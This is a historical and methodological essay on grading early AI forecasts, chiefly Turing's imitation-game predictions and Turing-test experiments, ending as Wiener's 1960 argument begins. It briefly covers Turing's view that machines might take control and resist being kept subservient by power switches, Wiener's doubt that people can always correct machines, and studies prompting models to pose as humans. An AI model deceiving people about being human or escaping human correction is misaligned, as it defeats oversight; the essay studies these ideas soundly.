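# Did the Early Pioneers of Computing Foresee Artificial Intelligence? How to Judge Old Forecasts

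## The claim about the pioneers, and the rules for testing it

Artificial intelligence (AI), the part of computing that deals with machines doing things that require intelligence in people, is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1950, when only a few such computers existed, the British mathematician Alan Turing published a paper on whether machines could think. Five years later, four American researchers introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. By the mid-1960s, the small group working on the subject had published forecasts about chess, language, unemployment, machines that learn and machines that design better machines.

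Nearly all the dates the pioneers named have passed, and machines that can hold a conversation or beat any human at chess are now common. It should therefore be possible to compare what the pioneers expected with what happened, but people who have tried have reached opposite conclusions.

### Two opposite verdicts

Many people believe that the pioneers got nearly everything right, but this strong claim has no obvious author. Named authors make narrower claims. In *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the centenary of Turing's birth, Muggleton argues that Turing's 1950 article foresaw many of the developments of the previous fifty years, including the use of formal logic and the need for machines that learn. This claim covers many developments rather than nearly all, and only one pioneer. Lemire (2016), in *We are passing the Turing test right on schedule*,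 also credits Turing with getting the date right, although Turing had written "about fifty" years and 2016 was sixty-six years after 1950. In *Aivar Kulli ajalootund. Tehisaru vanaisa Norbert Wiener*, written for Estonia's public broadcaster, Kull recommends the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), as a far-sighted guide to present arguments about AI.

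The unfavourable verdict is easier to find in print. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2021) writes, "Overconfident predictions about AI are as old as the field itself." She gives four early examples. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported the US Navy's hopes for the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early learning machine. Herbert Simon said that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Claude Shannon expected something close to a science-fiction robot in ten or fifteen years, and Marvin Minsky forecast that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation. Decades of alternating enthusiasm and disappointment followed. At the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, John McCarthy, who had coined the field's name, conceded that AI "was harder than we thought".

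But the two sides mostly quote different things. Three of Mitchell's four items include a length of time, and that is the part that was wrong. Muggleton writes largely about methods, and Kull about warnings. A person can be right about what machines will do and badly wrong about when, so both verdicts might be based on accurate quotes from the same few people.

The two sides sometimes use the same material. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* is about the same warnings from Wiener that Kull finds far-sighted. A reader can't learn from either "far-sighted" or "alarmist" which of Wiener's statements came true.

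The claim that AI forecasters were over-optimistic also needs narrowing. In a review of past AI forecasts, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) found that the second great wave of enthusiasm, in the early 1980s, seems to have been more about commercially useful programs for narrow jobs than about human-level machine intelligence. That term means a machine that can do all the intellectual work an average adult can. Someone who promised a good program for one job and delivered a mediocre one did overpromise, but that failure is not evidence about forecasts of human-level machine intelligence.

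### Who counts, and out of how many

A pioneer here is someone who published expectations about intelligent machines between the late 1940s and 1970, and who either helped to build the early computers and programs or worked closely with people who did. The definition covers Turing, Wiener, the Dartmouth group to which Minsky belonged, Rosenblatt, who worked separately on the perceptron, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and the statistician I. J. Good. It favours people who took the idea of thinking machines seriously, so they will almost automatically do well on the question of whether such machines were possible. Many people who built early computers had no part in AI, and a history in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, treats the "giant brain" talk of the first years, the invention of AI and the creation of computer science as separate episodes. Another article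 in the magazine describes a different sample, the computing pioneers whom Chris Evans interviewed in the mid-1970s about what they had once expected computing to become. The sceptics and the cautious people of the period therefore have to go through the same test as the famous names.

To test whether the pioneers got "nearly everything right", we need to know how many forecasts they made in total. Ten correct forecasts out of twelve would be a remarkable record, but someone with no special insight might get about ten right out of two hundred. A list of the ten correct forecasts would look the same in both cases. Muehlhauser (2012) drew up a timeline of early texts that anticipate later worries about AI, including a 1947 story by Jack Williamson in which machines ordered to protect people from harm lobotomise those who resist. The timeline is useful as a history of ideas, but it can't show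 how often these writers were right because it leaves out whatever else they expected.

Good's best-known paper shows how much can be overlooked. The blogger jefftk (2026) explains in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that they had only seen people cite it for one paragraph, on what Good called an "intelligence explosion", and so read the rest. The paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". By this term Good meant a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. The opening sentence is also a claim about the future, so it should be included in the count.

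"Everything" is also ambiguous. It may mean everything the pioneers said, some of which came true, or everything that has since happened in AI, some of which they foresaw. *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (Yu, 2026) applies the second meaning to fiction. Yu listed the main features of AI as people really built and sold it, then scored famous stories against the list, and a novella by Ted Chiang scored highest. This is a sensible way to find the story most like the present. But wrong guesses about anything off the list don't lower a story's score, and Yu wrote the list knowing how AI had turned out. A test of foresight must start with everything a text claims and check what came of each claim.

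Nobody has a complete inventory of what the pioneers claimed. A grader can still assess whole texts instead of famous sentences, and record the embarrassing claims along with the good ones. The choice of whom to read can still bias the result, since people tend to choose forecasters after seeing who was right. Collections of forecasts also have gaps. Open Philanthropy found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one widely used set came from only three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of futurists of the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

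### Four kinds of prediction

Most disputes about old forecasts concern dates, but many of the pioneers' statements are undated. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) defines a prediction more broadly, as any falsifiable statement about future AI. People who accept such a statement must expect to see something different from what people who reject it expect. The paper sorts these statements into four kinds.

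- Timelines and outcomes give a date for some achievement. When the date comes, one looks.
- Scenarios are conditional: if certain conditions hold, certain things follow. Their example is that a human-level AI which is cheap to run and easy to copy would cause mass unemployment.
- Plans are claims that whoever carries out a given programme of work will reach a given goal, for instance that one can build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
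- Issues and metastatements are general claims about the field or an approach to it. This kind takes in proofs that AI is impossible, and also warnings that AIs of most designs would behave in certain dangerous ways.

The kinds of forecast fail in different ways, and a grader who ignores this will judge some of them unfairly. A scenario can fail only after its condition has been met. If nobody has yet built Good's ultraintelligent machine, then his claim about what would follow is neither a hit nor a miss, and neither camp may count it. A plan's defenders can always answer that nobody tried hard enough or for long enough, so a plan can be fairly tested only if its author said how much effort would be enough. Armstrong and colleagues class the Dartmouth proposal as a plan, and it did specify an effort of ten people for two months.

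### Getting a testable claim out of a vague text

Old texts rarely state their claims in a form that can be graded, so Armstrong and colleagues describe how to extract one that can. The grader first finds the part of the text that some outcome could contradict and states it separately. If a key term is obscure, the grader reads the whole work to learn what its author would count as an instance and, more importantly, what the author would not. The grader then brings out the unstated assumptions. The aim throughout is to find the most reasonable falsifiable version of the claim, leaving the question of its truth for later. Armstrong and colleagues borrow a warning from the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, whose satirical manual of debating tricks opens with the advice to stretch an opponent's claim as wide as possible and to shrink one's own. Admirers of Turing and debunkers of Simon will both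 be tempted to distort the original claims in this way.

Two of their examples show how the method works. The philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that is true in a formal system but that the system cannot prove. It is hard to see what observation would test this, since Lucas put no limit on what such a machine could accomplish. They extract from his argument the testable claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. Bruce Edmonds used a mathematical result to show that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. This is compatible with a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it hardly constrains the future, even though it first appears to rule AI out.

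This is in some tension with the rule against weakening. "Self-reference will be a problem" is much milder than "AI is impossible", as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, and if the mild claim came true, Lucas would deserve no credit for the strong one. It seems safest to record both claims, grading the extracted one and listing the original separately, even if the original has to be marked as ungradable.

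It is just as easy to strengthen a forecast by accident. Armstrong and colleagues give "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000" as their example of a dated prediction, with Turing as the source. Turing's own prediction, which Lemire quotes in full, was weaker. He believed that in about fifty years it would be *possible* to programme a computer to play the imitation game (a judge tries by typed conversation to tell a machine from a person) so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of the right answer after five minutes. The short version omits the five minutes, the average judge and the 70 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues mention a 30% pass rate elsewhere in the paper, so this is only shorthand, but people who debate forecasts in shorthand will end up judging predictions that nobody made.

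They also suggest a way to keep a predictor's reputation from affecting the grade. People who admire someone in one respect tend to rate that person highly in others, so a grader ought to read predictions without knowing who made them. Where that is impossible, they suggest imagining a different author, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If the grade changes with the name, it is flawed. They propose this check for predictions by non-experts, but it seems at least as necessary for Turing's.

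### The procedure for every case

Each forecast goes through the same five steps. The first is to read the sentence in its context and identify who is speaking. For example, the perceptron passage that Mitchell quotes is a newspaper's account of what the Navy expected, not a statement by Rosenblatt. The second step is to extract the forecast as described above, keeping every qualification.

The third step is to fix the resolution criterion, the rule that decides whether the forecast came true, and to take it from the forecaster's own words. A grader who supplies the criterion afterwards chooses it knowing what happened. Present-day forecasts show how much the criterion matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, cites a survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that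 outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though a casual reader might take the two phrases for synonyms.

The fourth step is grading, under five headings.

| Heading | Question | What a miss looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Can a machine do it? | Declaring impossible what a machine later did |
| Route | By what method? | Expecting hand-written rules where learning from data did the job |
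| Order | Which abilities come first? | Expecting easy progress on sight and hard going on algebra, and getting the reverse |
| Date | When? | Naming ten years for something that took fifty |
| Consequences | What follows for people? | Announcing an effect on work or war that did not come |

Under each heading, this report grades an author's claim as right, partly right, wrong, still open, or too vague to grade. If an author made no claim under a heading, such as the route, the report leaves it blank and excludes it from the count. Verdicts also go out of date. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had completed the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal "even today". One of those tasks was to make machines use language, so anyone grading the proposal in late 2026 needs to check that task again.

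The last requirement is a comparison forecast, which is either what an informed person of the same year would have predicted or the result of a simple rule such as "the present trend continues". A writer of 1955 who said that computers would get faster was right, but deserves almost no credit for it. The comparison also helps separate whether a forecast was correct from whether it was reasonable, which are easily confused in hindsight. Armstrong and colleagues judge the Dartmouth proposal wildly inaccurate, but they think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time, because it came from people with direct experience of what computers could do. To see that, they say, one has to put aside all knowledge of later events. The Open Philanthropy review shows how hard this is, as its author admits he is unsure whether the critics of early AI would have persuaded him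 at the time, or whether he would have thought to ask the right sceptical questions.

### Probabilities and the Brier score

When a forecaster attaches a probability to a claim, a number can take the place of the grade. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome set at 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, put 85% on an AI system's scoring above 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by the end of August 2026. The two possible scores for that forecast are:

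It happens: (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225

It does not happen: (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225

A confident forecast improves the score a little when it is right and worsens it a lot when it is wrong. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so a forecaster whose average over many questions is above 0.25 would have done better by always answering 50%.

Almost none of the pioneers' forecasts can have a Brier score, because almost none of them state a probability. Turing "believed", Shannon "confidently expected", and Simon wrote "will". One could translate "confidently expect" into 90%, but the score would then measure the judgment of whoever chose that number, already knowing how things turned out. Even when a forecast includes a percentage, it may not be the forecaster's confidence. Turing's 70 per cent is the judge's success rate, which is part of the outcome he described, and he gave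 no figure for his own confidence in that outcome. Recent forecasts can be misread in the same way. *2025 in AI predictions* includes the entry "75% on humanity's last exam by the end of the year", where the 75% is a mark on a very hard academic test. The collection grades it false, since the best mark was 37.2%. The entry is easy to grade because it names a test and a deadline, even though it can't have a Brier score. A looser entry, about a serious incident, is graded only "likely false".

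A Brier score provides little information unless it is averaged over many settled forecasts by the same person or method. Sarma and colleagues report that the field still lacks such sets of forecasts.

### One sentence, worked through

Take the sentence "machines will one day think", which is nobody's in particular and sums up what many people believe the pioneers said.

The first difficulty in testing the claim is the word "think". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a speech that Simon delivered in 1957 for himself and Newell, which said that machines that think, learn and create already existed. Roughly half a century later, American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* listed programs that were unbeatable at chess and checkers, transcribed voicemail and translated documents, but still found it unclear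 whether they added up to a "thinking machine". Since Simon and Newell were describing far weaker machines, the disagreement can't have been about what the machines could do. Turing had anticipated this problem. As American Heritage recalls in an article on the myth of artificial intelligence, he called the question whether machines think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a test.

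The part we can grade is therefore the claim about performance, that some machine will do tasks that people agreed, when the author wrote, took thought in a human being. The tasks have to come from the author's text. If it names chess, the author was right about possibility. The date is too vague to grade, because "one day" sets no deadline, and only a sound proof of impossibility, of the kind Lucas attempted, could show the claim to be wrong. The claim includes no forecast of route, order or consequences. For the comparison forecast, informed people of the time did dispute that such a machine was possible. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), Turing was answering a contemporary who had quoted Descartes to defend the special place of the human brain and of language. The claim therefore earns its author some credit, but not much, because it has no deadline.

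The remaining idea is that the machine *really* thinks, over and above anything it does. No outcome would settle that, so the verdict has to be "too vague to grade." Turing did make part of the idea testable by forecasting how people would speak, which can be checked. He predicted that by the end of the century, talk of machines thinking would be commonplace among educated people.

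## Alan Turing, 1947 to 1952: the imitation game, learning machines and loss of control

Turing discussed the future of machines in six lectures, papers and broadcasts between 1947 and 1952, and he didn't always give the same answer. People who quote him on the subject mostly quote one sentence from 1950.

In February 1947, Turing gave a lecture on the computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory in London. Copeland (2004) calls it the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence in *The Essential Turing*, an annotated edition of Turing's writings. Turing already had in mind a machine that could change its own instructions. According to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, an online history, he also estimated the brain's memory at about 10¹⁰ binary digits.

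In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing considered how to build such a machine. He described "unorganised machines", networks of simple units connected more or less at random, which a trainer could organise using something like rewards and punishments. The report also contains an early version of his test, in which a rather poor chess player has to work out whether the opponent is a machine. In a remark Copeland quotes, Turing added that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, which complicates any attempt to grade his forecasts.

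### The numbers in the 1950 paper

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing set out his main beliefs in one paragraph. He predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ could be programmed to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He also predicted that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

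By storage capacity he meant, in effect, the number of binary digits (bits) a machine can hold. The Manchester computer he was then using held about 165,000, so he was asking for about 6,000 times as much storage. Storage would have to double about every four years to reach that level in fifty years. Gray (1999), in his Turing Award lecture *What Next?*, called this technology forecast "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic". Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler (2009), in *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet*, were also impressed, since personal computers with a gigabit of main memory became common around the end of the millennium.

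But both were grading Turing's forecast of how big computers would be. He also wrote that he would be surprised if satisfactory play of the game required more than 10⁹ bits of storage, at any rate against a blind man. That claim has held up much worse. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the systems that have since played the game well, contains 405 billion learned numbers. Even at one bit each, that is about 400 times Turing's figure. Somebody may yet get a far smaller program to play as well, so the claim isn't refuted, but it shouldn't count as correct.

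Gray's retelling also makes Turing's estimate of the brain's memory look more accurate than it was. Gray says that Turing put human memory between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ bytes, and that the high end still stands. Turing cited estimates from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits and leaned toward the lower ones. Gray's own upper limit for the brain, 10¹⁴ bytes, is close to the top of that range, which Turing thought less likely.

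Turing added that the machines probably didn't need to be faster, because the parts of a computer comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells themselves. This guess looks wrong too, because the programs that have since done well at the game run on hardware far faster than anything in 1950.

Turing thought the real obstacle was programming. He produced about a thousand digits of programme a day, and he reckoned that about sixty people, working steadily for fifty years, might finish the job "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". The estimate follows from his storage figure, since 60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits comes to about 1.1 × 10⁹, with no holidays. He concluded only that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". Muggleton gives the passage a stronger reading in a set of lecture slides, taking it to mean that hand programming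 would need prohibitively many people. Three thousand person-years of labour is not impossible, but the estimate was probably much too low, because decades of hand-written conversation programs never produced a convincing player.

### The child machine

Turing's quicker method was to write a "child programme" with little built into it and then teach it. The experimenter would see how well the program learned, change it and try again. Turing compared the program's structure to hereditary material, the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it.

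Part of the teaching would use reward and punishment. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. Turing had taught one such machine a few things this way, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He also noted that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the amount of information conveyed can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem that way would be punished many times. So the machine would also need a language in which the teacher could give it orders.

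This is the best part of the paper as forecasting. The large language models behind today's chatbots get their abilities mainly by learning from text, with few hand-written rules about what to say. Turing used the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that a learner does not need eyes or legs as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He also expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, which fairly describes the people who train such models now. Muggleton's slides list many intermediate steps, from a 1968 learning program called Boxes through the revival of neural networks in 1986 to the statistical methods of the 1990s.

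Still, Turing got some details wrong. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Gonçalves argues in *Passed the Turing Test* that present systems vindicate Turing, but concedes that they learn very inefficiently and use far more energy than the human cortex, which Turing took as his model. Turing also left open the option of a child machine with "a complete system of logical inference" built in. That is much closer to symbolic AI, in which programs reason by hand-written rules, so he didn't choose between the two approaches that divided the next generation of researchers.

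Turing also described machines that help to write their own programs, and improve them by observing the results of their own behaviour, as "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". In a modest sense this forecast came true almost at once. In 1952 his Manchester colleague Max Newman described a chess routine that tries moves at random until it finds the right one, then rewrites its own instruction to play that move first. Newman said that such a routine "could certainly be made now". I. J. Good later made the much larger claim that machines could design better machines.

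### Telepathy

Turing answered nine objections to thinking machines. Admirers seldom quote the page on the last, which came from extrasensory perception. Turing thought this objection quite a strong one. He wrote that the statistical evidence, "at least for telepathy, is overwhelming", and feared that telepathy might be especially relevant to thinking. He imagined an interrogator asking a man and a machine to name the suit of a hidden card. A telepathic man might be right 130 times in 400, while a machine guessing at random got 104, and the interrogator would know which was which. He proposed to prevent this by putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room".

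Scientists today generally don't accept that evidence. The passage implies that whoever ran the test would have to guard against mind-reading, though it isn't quite a forecast. It belongs in the inventory because Turing wrote about telepathy with more confidence than about machines, on which he offered conjectures and admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". A reader in 1950 who trusted his judgment on everything would have accepted his bad idea about telepathy along with his very good one about learning.

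### Fifty years or a hundred

In May 1951 Turing gave a BBC radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", the text of which Copeland prints. Turing kept the end of the century as his date but described a harder test. He thought that by then a machine could probably answer typed questions, in something like an oral examination, so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine had answered.

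Eight months later, Turing seemed to say something quite different in a discussion with Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. The BBC broadcast the discussion on 14 and 23 January 1952, according to the catalogue entry for the Turing Digital Archive's *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*. Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

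In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot relies on this reply when she calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the beginning of this century. But Turing did publish the 1950 forecast. It is compatible with the 1952 one because the two use different standards of success. In 1950 the machine only had to mislead the average interrogator three times in ten, after five minutes. Copeland reads the 1952 figure as a forecast that it will take until at least 2052 for a machine, with no questions barred, to fool judges as often as a man imitating a woman does in the original form of the game. A machine could meet the first standard decades before the second. So Proudfoot is right if passing means fully matching a human player, but wrong if it means meeting the 1950 standard.

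This reconciliation isn't perfect. The phrase "no questions barred" can't explain the difference between the two forecasts, since the interrogator of 1950 could already ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move. The difference must come from the time limit and the proportion of judges who are fooled, and even the difference in proportion may be small. Gray remarks, without citing an experiment, that in practice the judge seems to be right about 70 per cent of the time when a man imitates a woman. If so, a machine that achieved Turing's 30 per cent error rate would already match a human player.

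The 1951 talk is harder to fit in. Its standard, "extremely difficult to guess" with no time limit, is close to the strict one of 1952, yet Turing gave it the early date. He may have changed his mind in the eight months between the two broadcasts, or he may have been speaking loosely in one of them. His reply to Newman probably wasn't a slip of the tongue, since IEEE Spectrum reports that the four men read from prepared scripts and that Turing had revised his part the most.

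### What 70 per cent means, and who reached it

An interrogator who guesses at random will be right half the time, and a perfect imitation would reduce interrogators to that rate. Turing's standard is less demanding. A machine meets it as soon as interrogators are right only 70 per cent of the time and wrong 30 per cent, even though they can still tell machine from person better than chance.

Gonçalves doubts that anyone should grade the forecast this way. In *Passed the Turing Test* he argues that the game was a thought experiment, that Turing kept varying its conditions, and that the end-of-century experiment was partly propaganda for research on learning machines. Turing did say that conjectures are useful because they suggest lines of research, which gives this reading some support. But he also explained how to run the test, using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics of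 how often they were right. He gave the forecast a resolution criterion when he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described".

In June 1999, Gray invited his audience to try the conversation programs on the internet for themselves. He judged them still a long way from passing Turing's test, and saw nothing on track to pass it within ten years.

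Many of these programs competed for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which a jury questions a program through a terminal. By 2009 the record holder was Elbot, which according to Neumann and colleagues had convinced 3 of 12 interrogators (25 per cent) that it was human. Convincing one more would have raised the figure to 33 per cent, and Turing's admirers could have claimed that his forecast was less than ten years off. A difference of one interrogator is too small to settle whether he was right.

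An announcement like that came in 2014, for a program that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy called Eugene Goostman, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. IEEE Spectrum says that it did not pass, despite the headlines. Aaronson asked the program common-sense questions in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"* and got evasions and garbled sentences. He asked whether Turing had failed to imagine judges who wouldn't think of such questions, or who would accept banter as an answer. This is a weakness in the forecast, which specifies an *average* interrogator, who may not press very hard.

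The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, collected much more data through a public online test of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. With the best of their prompts (written instructions for the model), GPT-4 passed in 49.7 per cent of games. An older model, GPT-3.5, passed in 20 per cent, and ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that parodies a psychotherapist, passed in 22 per cent. Real people passed in only 66 per cent. Participants based their decisions mainly on linguistic style and on social and emotional traits, so a pass is rather weak evidence of reasoning.

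The follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), used a refined version of the prompt that had done best over 855 earlier games. The experimenters told GPT-4 that it was a worker on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They gave it a name, a location and a list of languages, and delayed its messages. Turing had explicitly allowed such methods in 1952, when he said that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks", including waiting before it answered and making spelling mistakes.

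A more recent experiment comes closest to the 1950 rules. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each participant talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. They ran the test on two independent groups, assigned conditions at random and registered their plan in advance. They tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1, both instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and used ELIZA and GPT-4o as baselines.

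| System | Interrogators took it for the human | Interrogators were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

In the last column, the first two systems are far below Turing's ceiling of 70 per cent. Jones and Bergen describe this as the first empirical evidence that any artificial system passes a standard three-party test.

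The ELIZA result shows that Turing set a low threshold. A few hand-written rules from the 1960s came within seven points of the error rate he wanted, so a score of 31 or 32 per cent is a small achievement. GPT-4.5's success doesn't depend on the lenient threshold, but its score of 73 per cent is odd, because interrogators who could find no difference between the two witnesses would have split evenly. They evidently noticed some difference and took it as a sign that the machine was the human.

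The test also gets harder to pass as the public learns more about the technology. In the 2023 test, people who knew more about language models, or who had played more games, were better at spotting the machine. The average interrogator in 2025 had probably used a chatbot, so GPT-4.5 had to fool more experienced people than Turing had in mind in 1950, when the average interrogator would never have seen a computer. However, the 2023 and 2025 figures come from the same two researchers and depend heavily on the prompt, so results from other groups would be more informative than more runs by the same pair.

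### How late was he?

The answer depends on which of his forecasts one grades.

| Forecast | Standard | Due | First met in these experiments | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950, with one witness at a time | Wrong at least 30% of the time | About 2000 | 2023 | About 23 years late |
| 1950, with a person and a machine side by side | The same, after five minutes | About 2000 | 2025 | About 25 years late |
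| 1951 talk | "Extremely difficult" to tell apart | End of the century | 2025, if five minutes is long enough | About 25 years late, or not yet met |
| 1952 discussion | Judges wrong as often as with a human player, no questions barred | 2052 at the earliest | 2025, if five minutes is long enough | About 27 years *early*, or still open |

The first two rows may overstate the delay a little, because Turing forecast when the feat would be *possible*, and a machine may be able to do something before anyone tests it. But the time between the two is unlikely to be long, because GPT-3.5 scored only 20 per cent in the 2023 test. Turing also wrote "about" fifty years, which allows for some error, but hardly for twenty-three years.

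The forecast in the last row, "at least 100 years", differs because it predicts no success before 2052, so an early success would refute it. Anyone who accepts the 2025 experiment as a full pass has to conclude that Turing, despite his reputation for over-optimism, was too pessimistic in his last recorded words on the subject. Someone who thinks a long, expert interrogation would still expose the machine can leave that row open, but can't also use the 2025 result to claim that he was right about the strict test.

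No comparable experiment has tested the forecast about language. Because it concerned educated opinion, only something like a Gallup poll could settle it, although Turing had opened the paper by dismissing as absurd the idea of using such a poll to decide whether machines think. As far as anyone can tell, the forecast had not come true by its date. Gray wrote in 1999 that few people characterised computers as intelligent. Many people now casually say that a chatbot is thinking, but anyone who says so in educated company should still expect to be contradicted.

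### The same sentence, graded in different years

Since 1999, graders have judged the same paragraph very differently. Gray praised the storage forecast, called the forecast of machine intelligence optimistic, and expected a machine to pass the test within the next fifty years. In 2009 Neumann and colleagues agreed on storage and reported that no program had yet passed, but that people considered it only a matter of years. By 2016 Lemire thought the test was being passed on schedule. In 2024 Gonçalves concluded that language models had passed it in the sense Turing cared about, by learning from experience without special tricks. The three-party result followed in 2025.

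Some of this is due to new evidence, since a forecast that missed its deadline can still turn out to be right about what was possible. But the graders also asked different questions. Gray asked whether people thought computers were intelligent, Neumann and colleagues looked at a prize, and Gonçalves considered a concept. If they left out the date Turing gave, a critic could safely call him wrong in 2009 and an admirer could safely call him right in 2025.

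The storage figure, which earlier graders praised, should now be judged more harshly, even though the half of the sentence they criticised looks better than it did. In 1999 a gigabit looked exactly right, because computers with that much storage had just become common and nobody knew how much the game required. Now that programs play the game well, the figure looks hundreds of times too small.

### Machines in control

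The 1950 paper contains almost nothing about what thinking machines would do to people, but Turing discussed this in his broadcasts. He gave one of them, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester. He expected machines to outstrip human powers soon after they began to think, and he said people should expect them to take control at some stage.

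"Can Digital Computers Think?" is more guarded. In it, Turing said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do. Even if people kept such machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this danger to the theoretical possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, but thought the danger from machines was much closer. He called it remote "but not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

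These remarks are hard to prove wrong as forecasts. The one about the millennium is conditional and allows a thousand years, so nothing before 2951 can disprove it. The other has no date. Turing deserves credit for raising the subject on the radio in 1951 and for seeing that an off switch might not settle it. But he gave superior ability as the reason machines would take over and said little about what they would be trying to do, the question Norbert Wiener took up in the same period.

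Turing was more concrete about work. Gonçalves reports in *Passed the Turing Test* that when the physicist Douglas Hartree assured the public that computers would replace only labour, not thought, Turing answered that the "masters", not just the "servants", were "liable to get replaced". He named no occupation, number or year, so his forecast is too vague to grade.

### The grades

IEEE Spectrum describes Turing as almost a lone voice on the side of the machines. Jefferson had said in 1949 that he wouldn't agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. In the 1952 discussion, he pointed out that ever since Descartes people had been promising an artificial man within a few years, "perhaps 3 or 4 or maybe 50". Hartree, whom Turing quotes with approval, left open whether a machine could think for itself even in principle. Turing was much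 better than these contemporaries at predicting what machines would be able to do, but no better at predicting when. Jefferson's warning about fifty-year predictions was sound.

| Heading | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Right for the imitation game; still open for the rest | Machines now mislead average interrogators far more often than he required. His hope that they would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields" has no deadline. |
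| Route | Partly right | Learning did the job that hand programming couldn't. He badly underestimated the storage and speed involved, and probably the amount of teaching. |
| Order | No claim | He considered starting with chess or with spoken English, said he didn't know which was right, and wanted to try both. |
| Date | Wrong | The game came 23 to 25 years late, and educated opinion had not changed by 2000. Computers of the size he named did arrive on time. |
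| Consequences | Still open | Machines have not taken control, and he allowed a thousand years. His remark about the "masters" is too vague to grade. |

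## Norbert Wiener, 1950 to 1964: machines with the wrong purpose, and mass unemployment

Norbert Wiener thought a machine could ruin its owners without being especially clever, if it worked fast and had the wrong purpose, whereas Turing thought machines might take control because they would become cleverer than people. In the same years, Wiener expected automatic factories to put so many people out of work that the unemployment of the 1930s would look mild.

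### The argument of 1960

Wiener began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people drew from this belief, that they could always step in and correct a machine.

His evidence was a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. The simplest game-playing machine scores each legal move by multiplying measures such as pieces won and freedom to move by fixed weights, then adding the results. It plays the move with the highest score. An opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the same trick forever. A learning machine also keeps a record of past games, and periodically stops to calculate which weights fit the games it won better than the games it lost. Wiener gave an example a few years later in *God and Golem, Inc.*,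 where the weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces might be 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4.

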